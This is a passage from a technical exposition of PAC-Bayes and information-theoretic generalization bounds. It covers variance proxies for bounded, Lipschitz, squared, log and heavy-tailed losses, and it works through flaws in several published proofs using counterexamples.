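For n = 10,000 this bound is 0.0050 with blocks of one example and 0.0071 with two blocks of 5,000. A single block gives an infinite bound for every prior. The true gap is about 0.4/n, or 0.00004, so with the capped loss the bound also shrinks as 1/√n while the gap shrinks as 1/n.

The paper prints a bound for this example that is smaller by a factor of √2. It comes from a separate result for losses between 0 and 1, whose proof misstates Pinsker's inequality. The correct inequality bounds the difference between two probabilities by √(kl/2), where kl is the KL divergence between coin tosses with those probabilities of heads, but the paper uses ½√kl. The sub-Gaussian corollary does not use this step.

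The corollary is also stated for the case where the sub-Gaussian inequality holds only on average over the prior. The proof supports this for blocks of one example, but a block of m examples involves the average of the mth power of each predictor's exponential moment, which can exceed the mth power of the average.

### An average over training sets

With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC-Bayes bound holds for the sample the user has, while the mutual-information bound holds for the average over the samples the user might have drawn. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) describes guarantees in expectation as the less specific of the two.

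Positive and negative gaps could cancel in the average. Xu and Raginsky avoid this by bounding the expected absolute gap, E|R(W) − r(W)| ≤ σ√(2(I(S;W) + ln 2)/n). In the running example, the bound rises only from 0.0500 to 0.0503.

A small average can still hide a few terrible samples. To cover them, Xu and Raginsky prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, over both the sample and the draw of W, the absolute gap is at most

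σ√(8(I(S;W)/δ + ln(2/δ))/n).

For I(S;W) = 50 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.45. The PAC-Bayes bound, which averages over the posterior, was 0.0515 for a sample with a divergence of 50. The difference comes mainly from dividing the information by δ. The divergence can average 50 even if it is 1,000 on 5% of samples and zero on the rest. PAC-Bayes uses the divergence for the actual sample, which would be 1,000 for any sample in that 5%.

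Frey and colleagues show that their block bounds have no general high-probability version with the usual ln(1/δ), at least when the blocks are a vanishing fraction of the sample. They construct an algorithm that nearly always outputs a predictor with zero loss on every possible example. With probability 1/(n ln n) (about one sample in 92,000 when n = 10,000), it instead memorises nearly all its training examples and is wrong on everything else. The bound on the expected gap still falls like 1/√n, but the gap on those rare samples is close to 1.

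The problem shows up in the full KL divergence but not in the block divergences for the actual sample, because their sum on a rare sample is only of order ln n. With the prior from the proof and small blocks, the full KL divergence exceeds 3n on those samples when n = 10,000, which makes the PAC-Bayes bound larger than 1.

### Finding the mutual information

The other drawback is that the user can seldom calculate the bound. PAC-Bayes uses the divergence of one known posterior from a prior the user chose, whereas I(S;W) depends on the posteriors for all possible samples, weighted by the unknown data distribution. Negrea and colleagues call this a significant barrier. I(W;zᵢ) and the block divergences have the same problem.

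Some algorithms limit the mutual information. If an algorithm selects from M predictors, I(S;W) is at most ln M. For the Gibbs posterior with a loss between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky show that I(S;W) ≤ 2λ, where λ is now the inverse temperature used in training. This limits the expected gap to √(λ/n), or 0.45 for λ = 2,000 and n = 10,000. They also quote a sharper bound, λ/(2n), which gives 0.10. Neither bound requires knowledge of the data distribution.

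Negrea and colleagues use part of the sample to estimate the information in the rest. They study stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step. They predict each step from a random subset of the examples, and the bound depends on how far the actual steps are from the predictions. In their experiments, this difference was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms in earlier bounds.

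Bu and colleagues instead estimate I(W;zᵢ) by simulation. They train a logistic regression with two input features on each of 5,000 independent training sets and apply a nearest-neighbour estimator to the resulting pairs of W and zᵢ. The estimated bound falls with n much as the true gap does. However, someone with 5,000 independent training sets could measure the gap directly by testing each predictor on another set.

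## Which losses are sub-Gaussian, and what can be used when one is not?

Every bound so far has taken σ² as given, but some losses have no finite σ². *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists several standard losses that can be arbitrarily large: the squared, absolute and Huber losses in regression, and the cross-entropy loss (or log loss) in classification. Whether such a loss is sub-Gaussian depends on the data as well as on the loss. An upper bound on the risk needs only half of the sub-Gaussian condition, though, and many losses that fail the full condition satisfy that half. Here the predictor θ is fixed and only the example z is random. (Averaging over a wide prior can still make Ψ infinite when every single predictor behaves well.)

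### Bounded losses

By Hoeffding's lemma, the 0–1 loss is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 1/4, and any loss between 0 and C is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy C²/4. A user can make any non-negative loss bounded by clipping it, which means replacing every value above C with C. The bound then applies to the clipped risk, which may be lower than the risk under the original loss.

If prediction errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, clipping the squared error at 9 lowers the risk only from 1 to 0.995. But the clipped loss has a proxy of 81/4 = 20.25. In the running example, with n = 10,000 and K = 53.0, the best λ then bounds the gap by 0.46, nearly half the risk. As shown below, a proxy of 2 is enough here without any clipping, which lowers the bound to 0.146.

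### Lipschitz losses

A function is L-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than L times the change in its argument. The absolute loss is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction error, and so is the usual Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear with slope 1 for large ones. If the data are Gaussian with variance s² in each coordinate, a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the data is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy L²s², regardless of the number of coordinates.

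To prove this, take s = 1 and write f(z) for the loss. For α between 0 and 1, let z_α = αz + √(1 − α²)·w, where w is an independent copy of z. Then z_α is standard normal too, and its correlation with z is α. Integration by parts against the normal density gives, for smooth functions f and g,

(d/dα) E[f(z)g(z_α)] = E[∇f(z)·∇g(z_α)].

At α = 0 the two arguments are independent, and at α = 1 they are equal. Integrating from 0 to 1 therefore gives the covariance of f(z) and g(z). Now choose g = exp(tf) with t > 0. Its gradient is t·exp(tf)·∇f, and the gradient of f has length at most L, so

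Cov(f, exp(tf)) ≤ tL²·E exp(tf).

The covariance divided by E exp(tf) is G′(t), the slope of the cumulant generating function. So G′(t) ≤ tL², and integrating from zero gives G(t) ≤ L²t²/2. The same argument applied to −f covers negative t. Other values of s follow because f(sz) is Ls-Lipschitz in z.

If the prediction error is normal with variance v, the absolute loss has variance proxy v. No smaller proxy works for every t, because large absolute errors are as common as large values of a normal variable with variance v.

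If the loss is an L-Lipschitz function f of a single sub-Gaussian error e with proxy s², it is sub-Gaussian with proxy 2L²s², even when the data are not Gaussian. This is twice the proxy for Gaussian data. To prove it, let e′ be an independent copy of e. By the symmetrisation argument we used for bounded variables, the centred exponential moment of f(e) is at most E cosh(t(f(e) − f(e′))). Since cosh(x) increases with |x| and |f(e) − f(e′)| ≤ L|e − e′|, this is at most E cosh(tL(e − e′)), which is at most exp(L²s²t²).

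### Squared loss and log loss

The squared loss is different. If e is normal with mean 0 and variance v, then

E exp(te²) = (1 − 2vt)^(−1/2) for t < 1/(2v),

and the expectation is infinite for any larger t. A sub-Gaussian variable has a finite exponential moment at every t, so the squared loss is not sub-Gaussian here, however small v is. With bounded errors it would be bounded and so sub-Gaussian.

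The log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If p never falls below some p_min, the loss lies between 0 and ln(1/p_min), and its proxy is (ln p_min)²/4, which is 11.9 for p_min = 0.001. Germain and colleagues bound the log loss by giving zero prior probability to every model whose loss can leave a chosen interval. Smoothing a language model's predictions can also bound its log loss.

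Without a floor on p, even a perfectly calibrated model can fail the condition. Suppose that the probability of rain each day is itself uniform between 0 and 1, and that the forecaster always states it correctly. Then

E exp(tℓ) = 2∫₀¹ u^(1−t) du = 2/(2 − t) for t < 2,

and the moment is infinite from t = 2 onwards. The loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1/2, whose tail is too heavy.

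Conditions on the data can replace the floor. In logistic regression with weights w and input x, the log loss is at most ln 2 + |w·x|, so it is sub-Gaussian when the inputs are Gaussian, although the proxy grows with the weights. When the model predicts a density instead of a probability, the log loss depends on the density's shape. A Gaussian density with fixed variance gives a multiple of the squared loss plus a constant, and a Laplace density gives a multiple of the absolute loss plus a constant.

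### Only small losses matter for an upper bound

In the proof of an upper bound on the risk R, each example with loss ℓ contributes a factor exp(t(R − ℓ)), where t = λ/n > 0. This factor is large when the loss is unusually small and close to zero when the loss is huge. If the loss is never negative, the factor is at most exp(tR), so its expectation is finite for every t, however heavy the loss's upper tail.

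A finite second moment is enough to make the bound quadratic. For any non-negative loss and any t > 0,

ln E exp(t(R − ℓ)) ≤ t²E[ℓ²]/2.

The proof starts from the inequality exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for u ≥ 0. Both sides equal 1 at u = 0, and the right-hand side minus the left has derivative u − 1 + exp(−u), which is never negative. Put u = tℓ and take expectations:

E exp(−tℓ) ≤ 1 − tR + t²E[ℓ²]/2.

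Since ln y ≤ y − 1, the logarithm of the left-hand side is at most −tR + t²E[ℓ²]/2. Adding tR to both sides finishes the proof.

A non-negative loss is therefore one-sided sub-Gaussian with proxy E[ℓ²]. If E[ℓ²] ≤ m for every predictor, the sub-Gaussian PAC-Bayes bound holds with m in place of σ², and with the best λ fixed in advance, the gap is at most √(2mK/n). The user has to supply m, as they did with σ².

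The predictor described earlier has a loss of 1,000,000 on one example in a million and 0 otherwise. The range of this loss gives a proxy of 2.5 × 10¹¹, but E[ℓ²] is only 10⁶. With K = 4.38, as for one of four classifiers, lowering the bound on the gap to 1, which is the true risk, requires 2.2 trillion examples using the range and 8.8 million using the second moment. Needing several million is reasonable, since the large loss occurs only about once in a million examples.

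The same proof works for a loss with any known lower limit a, after subtracting a from the loss. The proxy becomes E[(ℓ − a)²], which is smaller than E[ℓ²] when a is positive. For example, *More PAC-Bayes bounds* mentions the Pareto distribution with shape 3 and minimum 1 as a variable with variance 3/4 but no cumulant generating function. Subtracting the minimum lowers the proxy from E[ℓ²] = 3 to 1. The paper's other example is the log-normal distribution, which has finite moments of every order. Both distributions lack exponential moments only for positive multiples of the loss, so either one can be treated as sub-Gaussian in an upper bound on the risk.

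### The squared loss with Gaussian errors

E[ℓ²] equals the variance plus R², so it can be a wasteful proxy. For the squared loss, we can do better by using the tilting argument from the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. Weighting a normal error e by exp(−te²) gives another normal distribution, with variance v/(1 + 2vt). The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance w has variance 2w², so the tilted variance of the loss is

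2v²/(1 + 2vt)² ≤ 2v².

Integrating twice gives ln E exp(t(R − ℓ)) ≤ v²t², so the one-sided proxy is 2v². This is the smallest possible value, because it equals the variance of e² and a one-sided proxy cannot be smaller than the variance. Using the second moment as the proxy would have given 3v².

Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, use the exact formula for this case. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian with variance s_x² per coordinate and the label is w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance s_e². The error of a linear predictor w then has variance v = s_x²‖w* − w‖² + s_e², which is also its risk. For that predictor,

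ln E_S exp(λ(R − r)) = λv − (n/2)·ln(1 + 2λv/n).

They bound the right-hand side by 2λ²v²/n, which is twice the bound of λ²v²/n that follows from the proxy 2v². If every predictor in the class has v at most 1, the gap in the running example is at most 0.206 with their bound, 0.178 with the second moment and 0.146 with the proxy 2v². Optimising λ in the exact formula lowers the bound on the gap to 0.139.

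The table collects the proxies for a fixed predictor. The one-sided column is for upper bounds on the risk.

| Loss and data | Two-sided proxy | One-sided proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss with risk p | 1/4 | the smaller of 1/4 and p |
| Between 0 and C | C²/4 | the smaller of C²/4 and E[ℓ²] |
| Absolute loss, normal errors with mean 0 and variance v | v | 0.363v |
| Squared loss, the same errors | none | 2v² |
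| Log loss, probabilities of at least p_min | (ln p_min)²/4 | the smaller of (ln p_min)²/4 and E[ℓ²] |
| Log loss of the calibrated rain forecast | none | 1/4 |
| Pareto loss, shape 3 and minimum 1 | none | 1 |

The one-sided values for the absolute loss and the rain forecast are the variances of those losses. In both cases, tilting towards small losses can only reduce the variance, as it does for the squared loss.

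### Results that still need both sides

A lower bound on the risk, or a bound on the absolute gap, requires control of unusually large losses. The two-sided mutual-information bound requires this, as does Hellström and Durisi's method of removing λ, which averages over its positive and negative values. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses the same averaging method. The method fails for the squared loss with Gaussian errors because the exponential moment of the squared gap is infinite, but a grid of values for λ still works.

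Oracle inequalities usually need both sides as well. The PAC-Bayes bounds so far are what Alquier calls empirical, because they can be computed from the sample. An oracle inequality compares the risk of the learned posterior with the lowest achievable risk, so its proof also has to show that a good predictor's empirical risk is not far above its true risk. Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems*, prove their bound for both signs of the gap and say they include the negative sign for oracle inequalities. If the oracle inequality only has to hold on average over samples, one side is enough, because a fixed predictor's empirical risk equals its true risk on average.

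Alquier's faster oracle rates are based on the difference between a predictor's loss and that of the best predictor θ*. This difference can be far below zero when θ* has a large loss on an example, so the argument for non-negative losses does not apply.

When the loss has a heavy upper tail, the one-sided bound remains valid but may not be useful for learning. One very large loss in the sample can raise E_ρ r far above the risk, and a learner that minimises r may then reject a good predictor. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) explains that its guarantees cannot hold for ordinary empirical risk minimisation because empirical averages behave poorly. Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, replaces the average with a robust estimate of the risk. With three bounded moments, the resulting algorithm has nearly sub-Gaussian error, up to the quality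 of the prior. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* notes that Holland's bounds contain a term that may increase with n.

### Sub-gamma losses and other bounds on the cumulant generating function

When a loss has exponential moments only up to some threshold, or when it can be arbitrarily negative, a common substitute is the sub-gamma condition. With variance factor σ² and scale c, it requires

ln E exp(t(R − ℓ)) ≤ σ²t²/(2(1 − ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c.

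For small t this is nearly the sub-Gaussian bound, but it becomes infinite as t approaches 1/c. For n independent examples and t = λ/n, the gap is at most

K/(nt) + σ²t/(2(1 − ct)).

The best choice is t = 1/(c + σ√(n/(2K))). Substituting it gives a gap of at most

σ√(2K/n) + cK/n.

The extra term shrinks as 1/n, so for large samples and fixed K the bound is close to the sub-Gaussian one. For the squared loss with Gaussian errors, the opposite gap, r − R, satisfies the condition with σ² = 2v² and c = 2v. If v = 1 in the running example, the empirical risk exceeds the risk by at most 0.156, the sum of two terms that round to 0.146 and 0.011.

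Germain and colleagues proved a sub-gamma bound with λ = n, which gives a gap of K/n + σ²/(2(1 − c)). As in their sub-Gaussian bound, the second term does not shrink with n. The bound requires c < 1, and whether this holds depends on the units of the loss. They apply the bound to linear regression with the squared loss, where this restriction comes from averaging over a Gaussian prior, not from the loss of any single predictor.

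The theorem in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* whose proof groups the samples by the size of the KL divergence covers all these cases. It assumes only a one-sided bound, that the cumulant generating function of −ℓ is at most a convex function ψ(t) for t between 0 and some limit, with ψ(0) = ψ′(0) = 0. If KL(ρ‖π) ≤ n, the gap is at most the inverse of ψ's convex conjugate, evaluated at (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(en/δ))/n. In the sub-gamma case, the inverse conjugate at y is σ√(2y) + cy, which gives the bound above with a slightly larger K.

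The paper also covers sub-exponential losses, for which ψ(t) = σ²t²/2 only up to t = 1/c. If y is at most σ²/(2c²), the best t is within this limit and the bound is the same as for a sub-Gaussian loss. For larger y, the best allowed t is 1/c, which gives a bound of cy + σ²/(2c), at most 2cy. The paper gives (c + 1)y instead, which mixes units and is too small for some y when c is greater than 1.

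Another theorem in the same paper requires only a bounded second moment and allows losses of either sign. Let A be the average of ℓ(θ,zᵢ)² over the sample and the posterior, plus twice the posterior average of E[ℓ²], plus 1. The gap is then at most

√((2A/3)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ/δ))/n), where ξ = 2en(n + 1)²·ln(en),

provided that A·KL(ρ‖π) ≤ n. When that condition holds, the theorem needs only the posterior's average second moment, not a limit for every predictor. The inequality behind it covers gaps in both directions because an enormous loss in the sample also makes A enormous. But ln ξ is 31.6 for n = 10,000, so non-negative losses are often better served by the one-sided proxy. For the squared loss with v = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 50, this theorem gives 0.238, while the proxy E[ℓ²] = 3 with the same paper's ln(en) correction gives 0.195.

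### Losses with infinite variance

The argument for non-negative losses does not need a second moment. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, use the inequality exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p, which holds for u ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2. Repeating the earlier proof with this inequality gives

ln E exp(t(R − ℓ)) ≤ t^p·E[ℓ^p]/p.

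If E[ℓ^p] ≤ m_p for every predictor, the best λ limits the gap to

m_p^(1/p) · (pK/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p).

For p = 2 this is √(2m₂K/n) again, and for smaller p the rate n^(−(p−1)/p) is slower. Halving the bound requires 4 times as many examples for p = 2, 8 times as many for p = 1.5 and 2,048 times as many for p = 1.1. The right-hand side of the moment inequality is a valid ψ, so here too the theorem in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* lets the user choose λ after seeing the data.

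Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, gives uniform, mutual-information and PAC-Bayes bounds at this rate, assuming a finite moment of order 1 + ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1. Eshima and colleagues extend the underlying tail bound from averages to other functions of independent variables. Their function must have an upper limit in each input, and its distance below that limit must have bounded conditional p-th moments. For risk bounds the function involves minus the loss, so the upper limit comes from the loss being non-negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, their result for a whole class of predictors limits every gap to

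2·Rad + m_p^(1/p) · (p·ln(1/δ)/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p).

Here Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses in the class can correlate with random signs. It replaces the KL divergence, so the bound needs no prior. However, the moment condition alone does not guarantee that Rad is small, or even finite.

The earlier *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) proves two-sided bounds for losses with a finite moment of some order above 1. It credits Vladimir Vapnik with the one-sided versions but reports that his published proofs seem to be incorrect.

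### Truncation and higher moments

Truncation splits the loss at a cut-off a. A bound for bounded losses handles the part up to a, and a moment condition handles the rest. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, develop this method, which comes from Alquier's doctoral thesis, for non-negative losses with E[ℓ^p] ≤ m_p. They set a = n/λ. Losses above a contribute at most m_p/a^(p−1) to the risk, because ℓ ≤ ℓ^p/a^(p−1) whenever ℓ > a. (The paper divides this term by p − 1, having omitted a·P(ℓ > a) from the tail expectation. For p > 2 the printed term can be too small, but with the λ below even the corrected term is only a small part of the bound.)

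For any γ > 1, one form of their bound is

E_ρ R ≤ γ·ln(γ/(γ − 1))·E_ρ r_a + γK′/λ + m_p/a^(p−1).

Here r_a is the empirical risk with losses above a counted as zero, and K′ is K plus a term of about ½ ln n. With λ = (n^(p−1)/m_p)^(1/p), the terms after the empirical risk shrink like n^(−(p−1)/p). This rate is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows.

However, the factor in front of the empirical risk is always above 1 (1.39 for γ = 2 and 1.05 for γ = 10). A larger γ brings it closer to 1 but increases the K′/λ term, which γ multiplies. For a posterior whose empirical risk stays well above zero, the best γ leaves a gap of order n^(−(p−1)/(2p)), which is only n^(−1/4) for p = 2. The fast rate is therefore useful mainly when the empirical risk is close to zero. With p = 2, the one-sided proxy E[ℓ²] bounds the gap itself at the rate 1/√n. Assuming more finite moments cannot improve that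 rate in general, because an average of n losses with positive variance fluctuates by about 1/√n.

Petreczky and colleagues use truncation to bound prediction errors for linear dynamical systems. They consider one stable system driven by independent sub-Gaussian noise. The learner observes its inputs and outputs for N time steps, but not its internal state. The candidate predictors are also stable linear systems, with uniform limits on their matrices. Because the noise is unbounded, the proof truncates it at a level proportional to ln N. For the quadratic loss, the proof also shows that, with high probability, all prediction errors stay below a level proportional to √ln(N²/δ). Below that level, the quadratic loss equals a clipped loss, which is Lipschitz.

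For a fixed KL divergence, the gap is of order (ln N)^r/√N, where r is 0 for bounded noise, 1 for Lipschitz losses and 3/2 for the quadratic loss. At N = 10,000, the logarithmic factor is 9.2 for Lipschitz losses and 28 for the quadratic loss. If the errors are independent and Gaussian and only an upper bound on the risk is needed, the proxy 2v² gives a rate of 1/√n for the quadratic loss, with no logarithm. This proxy does not cover dependent data or bound how far the empirical risk can exceed the true risk.

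The constants in the theorem for unbounded noise also depend heavily on the units of the data. If the noise has sub-Gaussian norm 1 (a measure of its scale), one constant is at least e¹⁹⁹. Recording the same data in units twenty times larger reduces that lower bound to about 1.9, but converting a Lipschitz loss back to the original units then introduces a factor of 20.

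## Must one variance proxy hold for every predictor?

Most of the bounds so far assume a single σ² for every predictor in the class. Linear models often violate this assumption because their loss can grow without limit as the weights grow. But Ψ(λ,n) averages the exponential moment over the prior, so the proof only needs an assumption about that average. Another option is to let the proxy σ²(θ) vary between predictors. The table shows what each assumption adds to K/λ in the bound on the gap.

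| Assumption | Condition | Term added to K/λ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform proxy | the same σ² for every θ | λσ²/(2n) |
| Hoeffding assumption | E_π E_S exp(λ(R − r)) ≤ exp(f(λ,n)) | f(λ,n)/λ |
| Predictor-dependent proxy | a proxy σ²(θ) for each θ | λ·E_ρ σ²(θ)/(2n) |

### The Hoeffding assumption

Alquier and colleagues require the inequality in the table to hold for some function f(λ,n) and all λ in some interval of positive values. For oracle inequalities, they also need it to hold with r − R in place of R − r. They describe the condition as Hoeffding's inequality integrated over the prior, with f of order λ²/n. Since f is by definition an upper bound on Ψ, it can replace Ψ in the general bound.

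Averaging over a prior with light tails can cover some unbounded losses. Restricting λ to an interval also helps, because the average may be finite only for small λ. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) likewise restricts its moment condition to a finite interval, which often allows a smaller constant.

Averaging over the prior is of limited help with predictors that have large variance proxies, because the average is of exponentials and the largest terms dominate it. In the running example, with n = 10,000 and λ = 2,059, predictors with proxy 1/4 contribute at most e⁵³ to the average. A predictor whose loss is normal with variance 1 contributes e²¹² times its prior probability, so it dominates unless that probability is below about e⁻¹⁵⁹.

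### Why a condition on one example is not enough

Germain and colleagues also average over the prior, but they do so for one example at a time. They call a loss sub-Gaussian with variance factor s² if, for every real t,

ln E_π E_z exp(t(R(θ) − ℓ(θ,z))) ≤ s²t²/2.

They say that this corresponds to the Hoeffding assumption. They then write the moment for n examples as a product of n one-example moments and conclude that Ψ ≤ λ²s²/(2n). But all n examples in Ψ share one θ, which makes their losses dependent once we average over θ. The product would be correct if each example had its own predictor, drawn independently from the prior.

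M(θ) denotes the one-example moment of predictor θ at t = λ/n. The true moment for the sample is E_π[M(θ)ⁿ], but the proof uses (E_π M(θ))ⁿ. By Jensen's inequality, the true moment is at least as large as the one the proof uses, so the mistake can make the bound too small.

Suppose that the prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two predictors. The quiet predictor always has loss 1, and the noisy one has loss 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have risk 1, so R − ℓ is always 0 for the quiet predictor and ±1 for the noisy one. The averaged one-example moment is

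(1 + cosh t)/2 = cosh²(t/2) ≤ exp(t²/4),

and the condition holds with s² = 1/2. For n examples, the correct calculation gives

Ψ = ln[(1 + cosh(λ/n)ⁿ)/2].

At n = λ = 100, this is 42.7, which exceeds the claimed limit λ²s²/(2n) = 25. The noisy predictor's own proxy is 1, and using it for both predictors gives a valid limit of 50.

The error can also make the final risk bound false. If a million noisy predictors with mutually independent losses replace the single noisy predictor and share its half of the prior equally, the one-example condition still holds with s² = 1/2. After seeing 100 examples, the user selects the noisy predictor with the lowest empirical risk, so the divergence is ln 2,000,000 = 14.5. With λ = n and δ = 0.05, Germain and colleagues' corollary limits the gap to 17.5/100 + 0.25 = 0.425. But in 99.8% of samples, at least one of the million has loss 0 on 72 or more of the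 100 examples, which gives a gap of at least 0.44.

One simple repair is to require the one-example condition for every θ, with the same σ², and to average over the prior only after multiplying over the examples. Rivasplata and colleagues follow this order when they bound the moment of a non-negative loss using its largest second moment over the class. Another is to assume a bound on the moment for the whole sample, as in the Hoeffding assumption. Alquier points out that such a bound can hold on average under the prior without holding for each θ.

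### Linear regression with a Gaussian prior

Germain and colleagues' main example shows how much the distinction matters. Their data come from the same linear model that Shalaeva and colleagues use, with true weights w*, input variance s_x² and noise variance s_e². The prior on the d weights is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s_π² per coordinate. Under the squared loss, the predictor with weights w has risk

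v(w) = s_x²‖w − w*‖² + s_e².

They want to show that the loss is sub-gamma, which allows exponential moments that are finite only up to t = 1/c. Since the loss is non-negative, exp(t(v − ℓ)) is at most exp(tv), and the average of that over the prior is

E_π exp(tv) = exp(ts_e²)·(1 − ct)^(−d/2)·exp(ts_x²‖w*‖²/(1 − ct)), where c = 2s_x²s_π².

This is finite only for t below 1/c because the prior puts mass on predictors with arbitrarily large risk. Their prior probability falls like exp(−‖w‖²/(2s_π²)), while exp(tv) grows like exp(ts_x²‖w‖²), and the growth is faster than the decay once t exceeds 1/c. The noise factor exp(ts_e²) is finite for every t, and so is the one-sided moment for any single predictor.

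With t = λ/n, the condition reads λ/n < 1/c. But this is again a condition on one example. For the whole sample, averaging Shalaeva and colleagues' exact formula for one predictor over the prior gives

Ψ(λ,n) = ln E_π [exp(λv)/(1 + 2λv/n)^(n/2)].

For fixed n, the denominator grows only like a power of ‖w‖, so it cannot offset the exponential. Ψ is therefore infinite for every λ above 1/c, however large the sample. The correct restriction applies to λ itself and is therefore n times stricter.

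In Germain and colleagues' experiment, the loss is a quarter of the squared error plus a constant, and c is 0.005. They use λ = n, which satisfies λ/n < 200 at every sample size. But Ψ is infinite once λ exceeds 200, so with λ = n the general theorem gives no bound for more than 200 examples, and their experiment uses up to a million.

The corollary is stated for every posterior, but it is false for some. With 10,000 examples in 20 dimensions, there is usually a direction in which the average squared input is about 0.92 instead of 1. If a Gaussian posterior with the prior's variance is centred ten units from w* in that direction, the gap is about 10² × 0.08/4 = 2.0. The divergence divided by n is at most 0.55, and the corollary adds a constant of 0.14, so it limits the gap to about 0.7. Nobody would choose such a posterior, and the Bayesian posteriors in the experiment stay close to w*, where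 the gap is much smaller. Still, the proof does not justify the values plotted for those posteriors.

Discarding the factor exp(−tℓ) has another drawback. The remaining bound on the one-example logarithm is roughly linear in t for small t, because the loss is no longer centred. To fit this into the sub-gamma form, Germain and colleagues use an s² that contains a factor 1/t. The constant added to the gap is then at least the prior's average risk, apart from the fixed part of the loss. In the experiment, the constant is 0.1408 and the average under the prior is 0.1403. The bound on the posterior's risk is therefore always higher than the risk of predicting with weights drawn from the prior.

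Shalaeva, Germain and colleagues later restated the old theorem with the condition λ < 1/c. They attribute the difference to the original's focus on λ = n and do not call it a correction. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*, summarise the 2016 result without mentioning the product step. They object that the bound does not depend on the sample size.

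### When does the regression bound converge?

Shalaeva and colleagues state that, for fixed λ, Ψ goes to zero as n grows. The expression inside their average over the prior does tend to 1 for each w, but Guo and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the average tends to 1. They prove that it does if

E_π exp(λs_x²‖w − w*‖²) < ∞.

A prior with bounded support satisfies this for every λ, and a Gaussian prior satisfies it for λ < 1/c.

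For the whole bound to converge, λ must also grow, so that K/λ vanishes. Shalaeva and colleagues propose letting λ grow like a power of n smaller than √n. They support this with the looser upper bound Ψ ≤ ln E_π exp(2λ²v²/n), which Guo and colleagues show is infinite for a Gaussian prior at every λ > 0. The v² in the exponent grows like ‖w‖⁴, and a Gaussian density falls too slowly to compensate. The upper bound remains infinite when the coefficient 2 is replaced with 1, as the sharper one-sided proxy 2v² allows.

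The exact formula is better than this limit but leads to the same conclusion. With a fixed Gaussian prior, λ cannot exceed 1/c, so K/λ is at least cK at every sample size. With Germain and colleagues' settings, K is about 68 at n = 100,000, so cK is about 0.34. Narrowing the prior as λ grows does not solve the problem either. If s_π² is below 1/(2λs_x²), the KL divergence of any Gaussian posterior centred at w from the prior exceeds λs_x²‖w‖², so KL/λ stays above s_x²‖w‖².

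A better solution is to remove the distant predictors. In the same experiment, ‖w*‖ = 1/2 and the noise variance is 1/9. Restricting the prior to weights with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 removes only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² of its probability. Every remaining predictor has v ≤ 2.36, and the loss, which includes v/4, has a one-sided proxy of at most 0.70. At n = 100,000 and K = 68, the best λ is about 4,400 and the gap is at most 0.031. The divergence does not increase, because the restriction raises the prior's density everywhere inside the ball. The posterior must also stay inside the ball, but a posterior concentrated near w* loses almost nothing when restricted. To calculate the proxy, the user needs to know bounds on ‖w*‖ and the noise variance.

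### Putting σ²(θ) into the bound

A proxy that varies with θ avoids the average over the prior. Suppose that the loss of each predictor has its own one-sided proxy σ²(θ), and apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to

h(θ) = λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) − λ²σ²(θ)/(2n).

For each fixed θ, the expectation of exp(h(θ)) over samples is at most 1, because the term we subtracted is the limit on the log-moment. Its average over the prior is then at most 1 too, even if σ²(θ) is unbounded over the class. Markov's inequality and the change of measure give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once,

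E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + K/λ + λ·E_ρ σ²(θ)/(2n).

The bound now depends on the average proxy under the posterior, so a predictor with a very large proxy affects the bound only if the posterior gives that predictor weight.

Casado and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind, in which a separate convex function limits each predictor's cumulant generating function. The bound holds for every λ at once and, like their bound for a uniform proxy, contains ln(n/δ) instead of ln(1/δ).

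The posterior that minimises the bound also changes. With a uniform proxy it was the Gibbs posterior, but now it is

ρ(θ) ∝ π(θ)·exp(−λr(θ) − λ²σ²(θ)/(2n)).

Casado and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off for the posterior between fitting the data, staying close to the prior and favouring predictors with small cumulant generating functions. In the example with one quiet and one noisy predictor, if n = 100, λ = 10 and the empirical risks are equal, the new posterior gives the noisy predictor a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50. The two predictors receive equal weight only if the noisy one's empirical risk is lower by λ/(2n) = 0.05.

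The penalty can act as L2 regularisation. If the loss changes by at most L times the change in θ, and its value at θ = 0 is the same for every example, then Hoeffding's lemma gives the proxy L²‖θ‖², so the new posterior penalises large weights. Casado and colleagues mention this case, with a constant four times larger. With a Gaussian prior of variance s_π², the new posterior is the same as the ordinary Gibbs posterior with a narrower prior, whose inverse variance is 1/s_π² + λ²L²/n.

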